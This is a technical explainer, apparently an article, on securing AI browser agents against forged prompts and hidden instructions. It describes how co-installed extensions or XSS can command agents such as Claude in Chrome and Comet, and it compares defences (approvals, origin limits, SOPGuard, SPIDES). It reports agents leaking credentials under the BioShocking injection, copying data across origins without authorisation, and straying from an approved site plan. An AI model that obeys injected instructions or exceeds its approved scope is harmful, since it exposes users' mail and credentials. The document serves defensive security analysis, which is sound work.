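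The phrase "without permissions" in the paper's subtitle needs the same qualification as LayerX's phrase, because Chrome does warn users about the match pattern. The gap is more about what the extension can do on a site than whether the user knew it had access. Access to local files is more worrying, because the Chromium project says that any way of reading them without the user's permission may be a security bug.

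Lim and colleagues report that Google acknowledged the threat, but Google still tells developers that a content script declared in the manifest needs no host permission. The researchers propose a stricter separation between content scripts and host permissions, and finer control over sensitive functions. This could stop a content script from sending stolen data out directly. It would protect an agent less, because the script in ClaudeBleed only had to send a message from the page, and Chrome attributes such a message to the page.

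### Lists of permitted senders

The agent's `externally_connectable` setting controls who can message it. Its patterns for web pages specify a scheme, a host and a path, and can use wildcards for parts of them. In an example from Opera's *Match patterns*, `*://mail.google.com/*` covers one host over both http and https, so a pattern that names an exact host can still match more than one origin. This matters on a hostile network, where an attacker can forge an http page but would need a valid certificate to forge an https one.

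Google's own examples are not very strict. Its security advice includes a sample manifest for a "Super Safe Extension" that accepts messages from every subdomain of google.com, the kind of pattern that exposed Comet and Claude in Chrome. The sample code checks the sender's ID, but a message from a web page does not have one.

Anyone can find out an extension's ID, but an extension from Google's store cannot take another's ID, and Chrome checks that the code under an ID from the store is genuine. However, someone who loads an extension by hand can give it any ID, as SquareX did with Comet.

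A developer who wants to block all outside messages has to include the setting and leave both lists empty. If the developer deletes the setting, every other extension can connect by default, according to Google's *externally_connectable*.

Native messaging has the strictest list because it accepts only exact extension IDs. A developer can restrict it further by making the connection optional. Summarize's *Chrome enterprise* describes an extension whose companion program accepts a single ID. Chrome asks for permission to contact the program only when the user turns on a feature that needs it. This protects users who never need the connection, but it doesn't stop other local programs from contacting the companion directly.

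### Why a page cannot prove who sent a message

In February 2026 Skenderovic, a developer of data-protection software, asked Google's extension team how an extension could check messages from a script it had placed in a page's main world, since the sender's ID was always missing (*Externally connectable and sanitize senders*, 2026). Google's Oliver Dunk explained that Chrome cannot supply the ID because the page's own scripts run in the same environment, which makes their messages and the extension script's "indistinguishable". He advised treating every such message as untrusted.

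An agent that takes orders from its vendor's website has the same problem. To tell the vendor's code from an injected script, the agent's extension would need the page to present some proof that the script cannot. Three kinds of proof seem possible, and a script from a co-installed extension can obtain each of them:

- The page could hold a secret key. The injected script can read what the page reads, or change the page's code so that it hands over the key.
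- The browser could store a key that the page can use but not copy. The script can then have the browser use it in the page's name.
- The vendor's server could issue a proof for each message. The script can request one in the user's signed-in session, as the page does.

The extension cannot prove its identity to the page either, because an injected script can intercept the reply or forge one. Websites normally restrict which scripts may run with a response header called Content-Security-Policy, but this cannot reliably keep injected scripts out because Chromium lets an extension with access to the site remove the header.

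Skenderovic had found a partial solution. The data-protection extension accepts one connection per document and opens it before the website's own scripts start, so a malicious website is too late to connect. Other extensions can also start early, but Skenderovic deliberately left them out of scope, reasoning that a malicious extension can do whatever its developer wants without tampering with another extension. That is reasonable for a tool that watches for data leaks, but not for an agent, whose extension can reach sites that the attacker's extension cannot.

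Dunk mentioned that browser makers are discussing a new channel between scripts in the main world and the isolated world. It might help where both ends belong to one extension. But in Comet and Claude in Chrome, one end was the vendor's website, whose code shares the main world with any code that other extensions inject there.

### What signed requests would and would not stop

After ClaudeBleed, LayerX recommended that the page and the extension authenticate each other, for example with signed requests. This would not have prevented the attack LayerX had just demonstrated, because the attack's script ran in the main world of claude.ai, where it could have obtained a signature in one of the three ways above. The attacker would have had to write a better script but would not have needed more access.

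Signing messages would help against weaker attackers. If only the main site could sign them, an XSS flaw on a forgotten subdomain would no longer be enough to command the agent, though listing an exact origin in the manifest does the same with less work. Including a single-use number in each signed message would also stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and resending it.

Signing commands on the vendor's server also lets the vendor check them. Anthropic could have its server refuse everything except the nine preset tasks, or cut off an account that suddenly requests hundreds of signatures. These checks restrict the commands but don't identify the sender, so a script that requests a permitted task would still get a signature.

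LayerX also proposed tying each approval to one action with a single-use token. This could work as long as the user gives the approval outside the web page. LayerX observed that another extension cannot directly operate the approval prompts in Claude's side panel. If the same prompt appeared on claude.ai, an injected script could click it, and the token would be no safer than a signing key.

### Taking orders outside the web page

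If the vendor can't trust that messages from the web page come from the user, it can move the conversation to one of the extension's own pages, such as Claude's side panel, where Chrome prevents other extensions from running scripts. When the user types a task into the panel, the panel sends it to the service worker over the extension's internal channel. The service worker can then contact the vendor's server directly. The website is not involved, so the developer can close the external listener.

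Claude in Chrome already works largely this way, but it lost the benefit by also accepting tasks from claude.ai. Perplexity would have more to rebuild, because Comet's side panel is a web page. A company that makes the whole browser can build the interface into it, as Brave did with Leo.

The vendor's server also has to enforce the separation between the panel and the website. Anthropic's server did not do this for Claude Dispatch, which accepted tasks from any signed-in session on claude.ai. A separate panel protects the agent only if the panel has a credential that a session on the website cannot obtain.

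This is less convenient for the vendor because, as with Leo, every change to the panel has to go out as an update, and Google reviews updates to extensions in its store. A website could still have a button that opens an empty panel for the user to type in.

Users may click to allow something they did not intend to, even in a protected panel. Extensions can open and position windows because window managers need this ability, and Chromium generally does not treat it as a security bug when an extension uses this to trick users into clicking. The prompt therefore needs to make clear what it will allow, though a hurried user may still make the wrong choice.

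### Pages that extensions may not touch

Chrome protects its own internal pages, whose addresses begin with `chrome://`, in much the same way. An extension can open or close the settings page, which tab managers need to do, but cannot read or change it. Extensions cannot open pages whose addresses begin with `chrome-untrusted://`, because some of those pages start other software as soon as they load.

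A page protected from extensions can still contain an unprotected one, as Chrome's Gemini panel did before January 2026. To protect such a panel, the browser maker has to apply every restriction on extensions to the inner page too, including restrictions on network rules.

Anthropic would have to persuade browser makers to protect claude.ai from extensions the way Chrome protects its Web Store. Browser makers might hesitate, because users have good reasons to run accessibility tools on a chatbot's site.

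### How Firefox and Safari differ

According to Mozilla's *externally_connectable*, Chrome and Safari let web pages send messages directly to extensions, but Firefox does not. A Firefox agent that took commands from its vendor's website would need a content script to relay them. A careless wildcard in `externally_connectable` could not expose such an agent, but a broad match pattern for the relay script could do similar damage. Another installed extension could still post messages to the relay script from inside the page.

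Firefox also does not show users the new sites that an extension update requests, whereas Chrome would normally disable the extension and ask the user for approval. Through version 126, Firefox's installation prompt left out the sites that a Manifest V3 extension requested, according to Mozilla's *host_permissions*. Since version 127, the prompt has listed them, including those that appear only in content-script patterns.

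In other respects the browsers have moved closer together. Mozilla's *Add optional_host_permissions in mv3* records that developers of Chrome, Safari and Firefox agreed to give optional site access its own manifest entry. All three browsers let users withdraw an extension's access to a site. On sites that Mozilla lists as sensitive, Firefox can also block extensions that Mozilla does not monitor. Mozilla could use this existing feature to protect chatbots by adding their sites to the list.

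Firefox, like Chrome, uses a list of extension IDs for native messaging. Safari doesn't need one, because a Safari extension can exchange native messages only with the application that contains it. A Safari equivalent of Comet's function for starting any local program would have to be part of that application.

### What a company can block

In Chrome, administrators of company computers can block every extension that is not on an approved list, refuse extensions that request certain permissions, and bar extensions from chosen sites. Microsoft names permissive extension policies as one reason why the fake AI tools it investigated in March 2026 reached so many workplaces. Edge users can install extensions from Google's store, so the attackers needed only one listing to reach users of both browsers.

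An approved list would have kept out most of those extensions, since few administrators would have approved them. It protects less well against an extension that turns malicious later, because the list identifies extensions by ID, and a bought or hijacked extension delivers its harmful update under the ID the company already approved.

Blocking extensions on chosen sites handles that case better. A company that uses Claude in Chrome could block every extension except Anthropic's on claude.ai. This would have stopped both ClaudeBleed and the forged click that Manifold found, even if the attacking extension was on the approved list. Employees would lose their password manager's extension on that site. For Comet, the rule would have to cover every perplexity.ai subdomain that can command the agent. It still would not stop an attack through an XSS flaw on one of those subdomains, because such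 an attack uses no extension.

Administrators can also use Chrome's policies to restrict native messaging. They can block particular programs, or allow only those registered for the whole computer rather than for a single user. According to That Privacy Guy, Claude Desktop put its registration files in the user's own folders, so Chrome would have ignored them under the second policy. Summarize gives administrators instructions for disabling its companion program in managed browsers.

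None of these rules applies to an employee's browser at home, even if it shares a Claude account with the work laptop.

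## What limits on the agent prevent

Extension permissions help control who can send an agent a message. Other controls limit what the agent can do once it has accepted a false instruction. Several of these work better against text hidden in a web page than against a forged prompt, because they compare the agent's actions with the user's request, and a forged prompt replaces that request.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the price of a kettle in two online shops. While the agent works, a script sends it a forged prompt telling it to read the user's latest email and send it to a stranger. The browser is signed in to the mailbox, and the agent's software treats the prompt as the user's. The attacker needs the agent both to read the email and to send it, so blocking either step prevents the leak.

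| Limit | Where the forged prompt stops | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each site | At the mailbox, unless the user has already allowed it permanently | Time, because both shops need permission first |
| Approval before each action | At the first step in the mailbox, if the user notices and refuses | An uninterrupted price comparison |
| Approval for one action, usable once | At the same step, even if the user approved something else in the mailbox earlier | The option of approving repeated actions together |
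| Separate rights to read and to act | At the Send button, if the agent may only read the mailbox | Time, if the agent should also fill a basket |
| Signed-out or separate profile | At the mailbox's sign-in page | Member prices, saved baskets and addresses |
| Prompt before reading a signed-in account | Before the agent reads any mail, if the user refuses | Time, if the user has an account with either shop |
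| Only the sites the task needs | At the mailbox, if the forged prompt cannot change the task | Time, if the comparison needs a third site |

### Why the limit belongs in the code

A vendor can put a limit in the model's instructions, train the model to respect it, or build it into the code that carries out the agent's actions. Only a limit in the code can stop a direct tool call, because the call never reaches the model. A second model that reviews the first one's plans can't stop it either, because there is no plan to review.

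Even when the model is involved, it may not keep to a limit. In Claude in Chrome's more cautious mode, Claude proposed a plan listing the sites it expected to visit, and the user approved it. When Zenity Labs asked Claude to summarise the open page, it proposed a plan to do so but then also went to Wikipedia. Zenity considered this an honest mistake, but if an agent can stray from the list by accident, the list would not keep a hijacked agent out of the mailbox.

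Chrome's agent has a firmer check. In the published code, the browser itself can hold a navigation to a different origin until it decides whether to allow it (Chromium, 2025). This check covers only navigation, and an agent can read a mailbox that is already open without navigating, so the function that reads open tabs needs its own check. The browser also has to protect its record of what the user has allowed, since Claude in Chrome left its own record open to any local program.

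### What an approval covers

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes two safeguards from the first preview of Anthropic's extension. Users could grant or withdraw access to each site, and Claude asked them before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

A site permission applies to every task, so a user who permanently allowed the agent to access their mailbox to sort newsletters has also allowed access for the forged prompt. Asking before each action is stricter, and a request to open the mailbox should look odd during a price comparison, but only if the user reads it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often miss warnings and that frequent prompts make them less careful. Zenity warns that approval fatigue could also lead users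 to switch to the mode without approvals.

An approval tied to one action would record exactly what the user agreed to, such as sending a particular text to a particular address. The code would refuse the action if any detail changed and discard the approval after one use. LayerX recommended something similar after ClaudeBleed. A single-use approval would stop a forged prompt from using an approval the user gave for another purpose, but the attacker could still trigger a new approval request. Chrome's approvals last longer, because once the user has confirmed an origin, the browser does not ask about it again, apparently until the task ends.

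Software that predicts users' decisions could answer some of these permission prompts for them, so they would see fewer. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a May 2026 study that examined what influences people's permission decisions and produced a model to predict them. However, if such a model mistook the forged prompt for the user's own request, it might well predict that the user would grant permission.

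### Reading, acting and signing in

Comparing prices requires only reading. An agent that is allowed to read a mailbox but not act in it cannot send email from it, though it might put the text of the emails somewhere else, such as in a review on a shop's site where it is allowed to type. If a tool returns its result to the sender of the message, as Comet's tools did, an attacker who sends that message can steal data using only the agent's permission to read.

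A separate browser profile protects the mailbox itself. Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's tools in a separate browser or a minimal engine, without the user's cookies, history or stored data. Users can sign in again there when a task requires it, but this takes time and exposes that account. Brave's experimental agent has such a profile. OpenAI's Atlas could also run signed out, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the signed-in setting stayed on until the user switched it off, even if they had needed it for only one task.

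Trail of Bits also suggests replacing general tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail. An agent that started the price comparison without the Gmail tool could not reach the mail. But a vendor might need dozens of such tools, and the agent would be less useful on uncommon sites.

LayerX recommends asking the user before an agent reads from a signed-in account. It made this recommendation after an attack it called BioShocking, in which a web page presented as a game led agents to abandon their usual rules. TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* reports that all six products tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude in Chrome, copied credentials from a GitHub repository and passed them to the attacker. This was a controlled test with the credentials in a plain text file, so the attack did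 not extract passwords saved in the browser, although the article's title might suggest it did.

None of the six agents flagged the theft as a violation of its rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed and Perplexity closed the report without acting. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* says the recommended prompt would cover repositories, email accounts and password managers.

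A browser cannot easily tell whether the user is signed in to a site. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a site may share its sign-in across subdomains or accept one from another company. Google's agent instead uses a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and asks the user before opening them. Google's description does not mention webmail.

### Trail of Bits' same-origin rule for agents

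In January 2026, Trail of Bits proposed extending the same-origin policy from scripts to agents. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- the chat, including its history and the code that runs the agent on the user's computer
- the outside servers that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each origin being a zone of its own
- the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites

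Trail of Bits then sorts harmful data flows between these zones into four classes: untrusted material entering the chat, private data from a website entering the chat, material from the chat changing something on a website, and material from the chat leaving in a request to an outside server. In one of the firm's tests, a web page made the agent sign the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might have entered private information. Stealing email through hidden text combines three of the classes, because the hidden instruction enters the chat, the emails enter it too, and the agent then sends them to an outside server.

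Under the proposed rule, the browser lists every origin whose content has entered the chat, and counts each file as a separate origin. What the agent may do depends on the length of the list:

- With no origin listed, it can make requests freely.
- With one, it can make requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it can make none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Web search returns text from many origins, so the agent could use it only while the list is empty.

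In the kettle example, the agent opens the first shop and may then contact only that shop. The rule blocks access to the mailbox, but also to the second shop. The user could attach both shops' pages by hand and ask for a comparison, since that needs no further requests.

The rule prevents much less if the forged prompt arrives in an empty chat. The agent can open the mailbox, which becomes the only origin on the list, and then send mail from it. The rule would not have stopped Claude from emailing a summary of the inbox to an outsider in LayerX's test.

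Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research, and no vendor appears to have adopted it in this form. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPGuard, a less strict version built into the open-source browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels data with the origin the agent read it from and applies the same label to any text the model produces from that data. Before the agent writes labelled data to a page of another origin, the browser stops and asks the user. Of the systems described here, SOPGuard comes closest to an approval for a single action.

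Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and found that all of them moved data between origins without authorisation, sometimes without an attacker. SOPGuard reduced such transfers to zero in their benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%. It would let the agent compare the shops without interruption. It would ask for approval before the agent pasted mail into an attacker's website, but not before the agent sent the same mail from the user's own mailbox, because that data stays within one origin.

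### How seven products treated other sites' data

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven products in January and February 2026. They put test pages on two domains, embedded some pages in others, and gave each agent simple requests by hand. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which let it operate websites. Microsoft supported the work with gifts.

| Product | Read an embedded page from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Read a masked password | Typed into a page when the user asked |
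|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | If signed in | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

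The researchers managed to steal data only on Atlas in Agent Mode. Instructions on a malicious page made the agent copy text from an embedded page into a form that the attacker could read. A malicious embedded page could also steal text from the page around it, which is more worrying because the embedded page could be an advertisement. Chrome, Claude and Comet had similar access to embedded pages, but their models refused the simple instructions in the test.

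A "No" in the table may mean that the browser withheld a capability or only that the model declined to use it. Copilot told the researchers it could not control websites, but Yashar and Shelev made Edge open one with a direct tool call. Tests through the chat can therefore miss tools that a message can call directly.

Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their memory. Near the end of the experiments, Comet answered a question by combining facts from pages the researchers had visited separately. This is a problem for Trail of Bits' rule because an instruction could pass through memory into a new chat whose list of origins is still empty. In July 2026, the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab reported that instructions planted in agents' memory files could succeed in later sessions.

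Brave, Google and Microsoft gave substantive replies to the study. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the paper, Perplexity had not replied, but the University of Washington's news release says the company declined the report. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude in Chrome because it can run scripts in web pages. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and other products have changed, so the table may not match current versions.

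### Google's limits on Chrome's agent

Google launched auto browse, Chrome's agent, on January 28, 2026. One of its example tasks was comparing prices across airline and hotel sites, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). A rule confining each chat to one origin would have prevented the agent from doing this task.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome does not show the agent content from any other origin, including content in embedded pages. In the kettle example, both shops could be read-only.

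The planning model proposes the origins, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Neither the gating function nor the critic receives untrusted web content, so text hidden on a shop's page cannot influence them directly. Chrome also restricts addresses the model generates to known public ones, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent tries to pause for the user's approval.

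These checks would probably stop an instruction to read mail hidden on a shop's page. A forged prompt is harder to stop because, if the software treats it as the user's new request, the mailbox becomes relevant to the task and sending a message appears to serve the user's goal. The main remaining barrier is the approval before sending. For stronger protection, the software has to take the user's request only from a place where websites and other extensions cannot write.

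Many agents don't verify that a prompt came from the user. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, including Sider, and all nine accepted forged prompts. To send one, the attacker first had to exploit a browser flaw to take over the process that displays a web page. Lee and colleagues recommend checking where each prompt originated and restricting access to stored data such as chat histories and keys for AI services.

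Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why Chrome read embedded pages from other origins in the University of Washington tests. By June 2026, the published code contained these checks on navigation:

1. The browser applies the company's policy, which may allow or block the site outright.
2. It consults Google's own lists of allowed and blocked sites.
3. It lets the agent continue within the same origin.
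4. For a different origin, it checks the list of sensitive sites and either asks the user or blocks the navigation.
5. If the origin is new to the task, it can ask Google's server or the user to confirm it.

Chromium (2025) also publishes a list of switches for these checks. One turns on confirmation for new origins, and another puts that confirmation in a trial mode, in which the browser records the server's refusals but lets the agent continue. The list does not show which settings ordinary users have. Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* in August that Google was limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not say whether the read-only set was in use.

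A company can block the agent from its mail site. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that allow or block auto browse on chosen sites. A forged prompt could not override such a block on navigation, because the browser applies it to every task.

### Following the data instead of the site

Zverev and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, argue that a same-origin policy is the wrong goal for agents. Such a policy interrupts legitimate tasks, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops in a notes app, and misses leaks within one site, as when an agent posts private account details in a public comment.

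In SPIDES, a proposed alternative, website operators label each part of a page to show whether they vouch for its content and which origins may receive it. The agent's software replaces untrusted or confidential parts with placeholders before the model sees the page. If the model asks to see the content behind a placeholder, that content's restrictions apply to everything the agent does afterwards.

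SPIDES asks the user before taking any action that might use the user's account and that untrusted content could have influenced. Data also needs approval to leave its permitted origins if anything untrusted influenced the transfer. The software enforces both rules, so they hold even if an attacker controls the model's output.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 artificial websites with 56 legitimate tasks and 56 attacks. Of the legitimate tasks, 22 required data to move between origins. Whenever a model processed the attacker's text, the researchers let the attacker choose the model's output, so the results did not depend on any model's ability to resist the attack.

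SPIDES blocked every attack, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard had done so well in its own benchmark because that benchmark covered only transfers between origins. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the legitimate tasks and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. These figures assume an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request.

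Forged prompts would weaken this protection, because SPIDES treats the user's prompt as trusted and its threat model excludes XSS. If a forged prompt told the agent to send the user's mail to a stranger, SPIDES would still ask the user first, provided the mail service had labelled other people's messages as untrusted. But a shop might label the user's delivery address as confidential and vouch for its accuracy. The agent could then send the address to an attacker without asking the user, because SPIDES would find no untrusted influence on the transfer. SPIDES also needs website operators to add and maintain the labels.

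### Whether layers are enough

In August 2025, Willison wrote that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was probably "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. Two days later, Anthropic announced its own extension and reported testing its autonomous mode on 123 cases of hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% after. Willison called even the lower rate catastrophic, and thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk.

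Google partly agrees. Parker calls prompt injection an open challenge and says layered defences are meant to make attacks difficult and costly. If the model follows a hidden instruction, the gating function may still block its access to the mailbox, and if that fails, the user may refuse to send the message. By Anthropic's figures, the success rate of attacks on its newest models has since fallen to between zero and 0.3%. At 0.3%, an attack on 100,000 users would still succeed about 300 times.

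Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. Google's gating function and critic both assess relevance to the user's request, and so does the safety check in Claude in Chrome's automatic mode. One forged prompt could therefore get past every check in either product that relies on the request. A signed-out browser profile or a company's block on the mail site doesn't rely on the request, so either could protect the mailbox even if the model and the user were both fooled.

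These stricter limits largely answer Willison's objections for tasks like comparing kettles, which need no private account. They do not help someone who wants an agent to answer mail, because that agent must be able to read and send messages, which is also what an attacker needs. The best remaining protection is probably to have the user approve each message separately, in a prompt outside the web page that shows the recipient and the full text. This would still rely on the user's judgement, which Willison trusts least.
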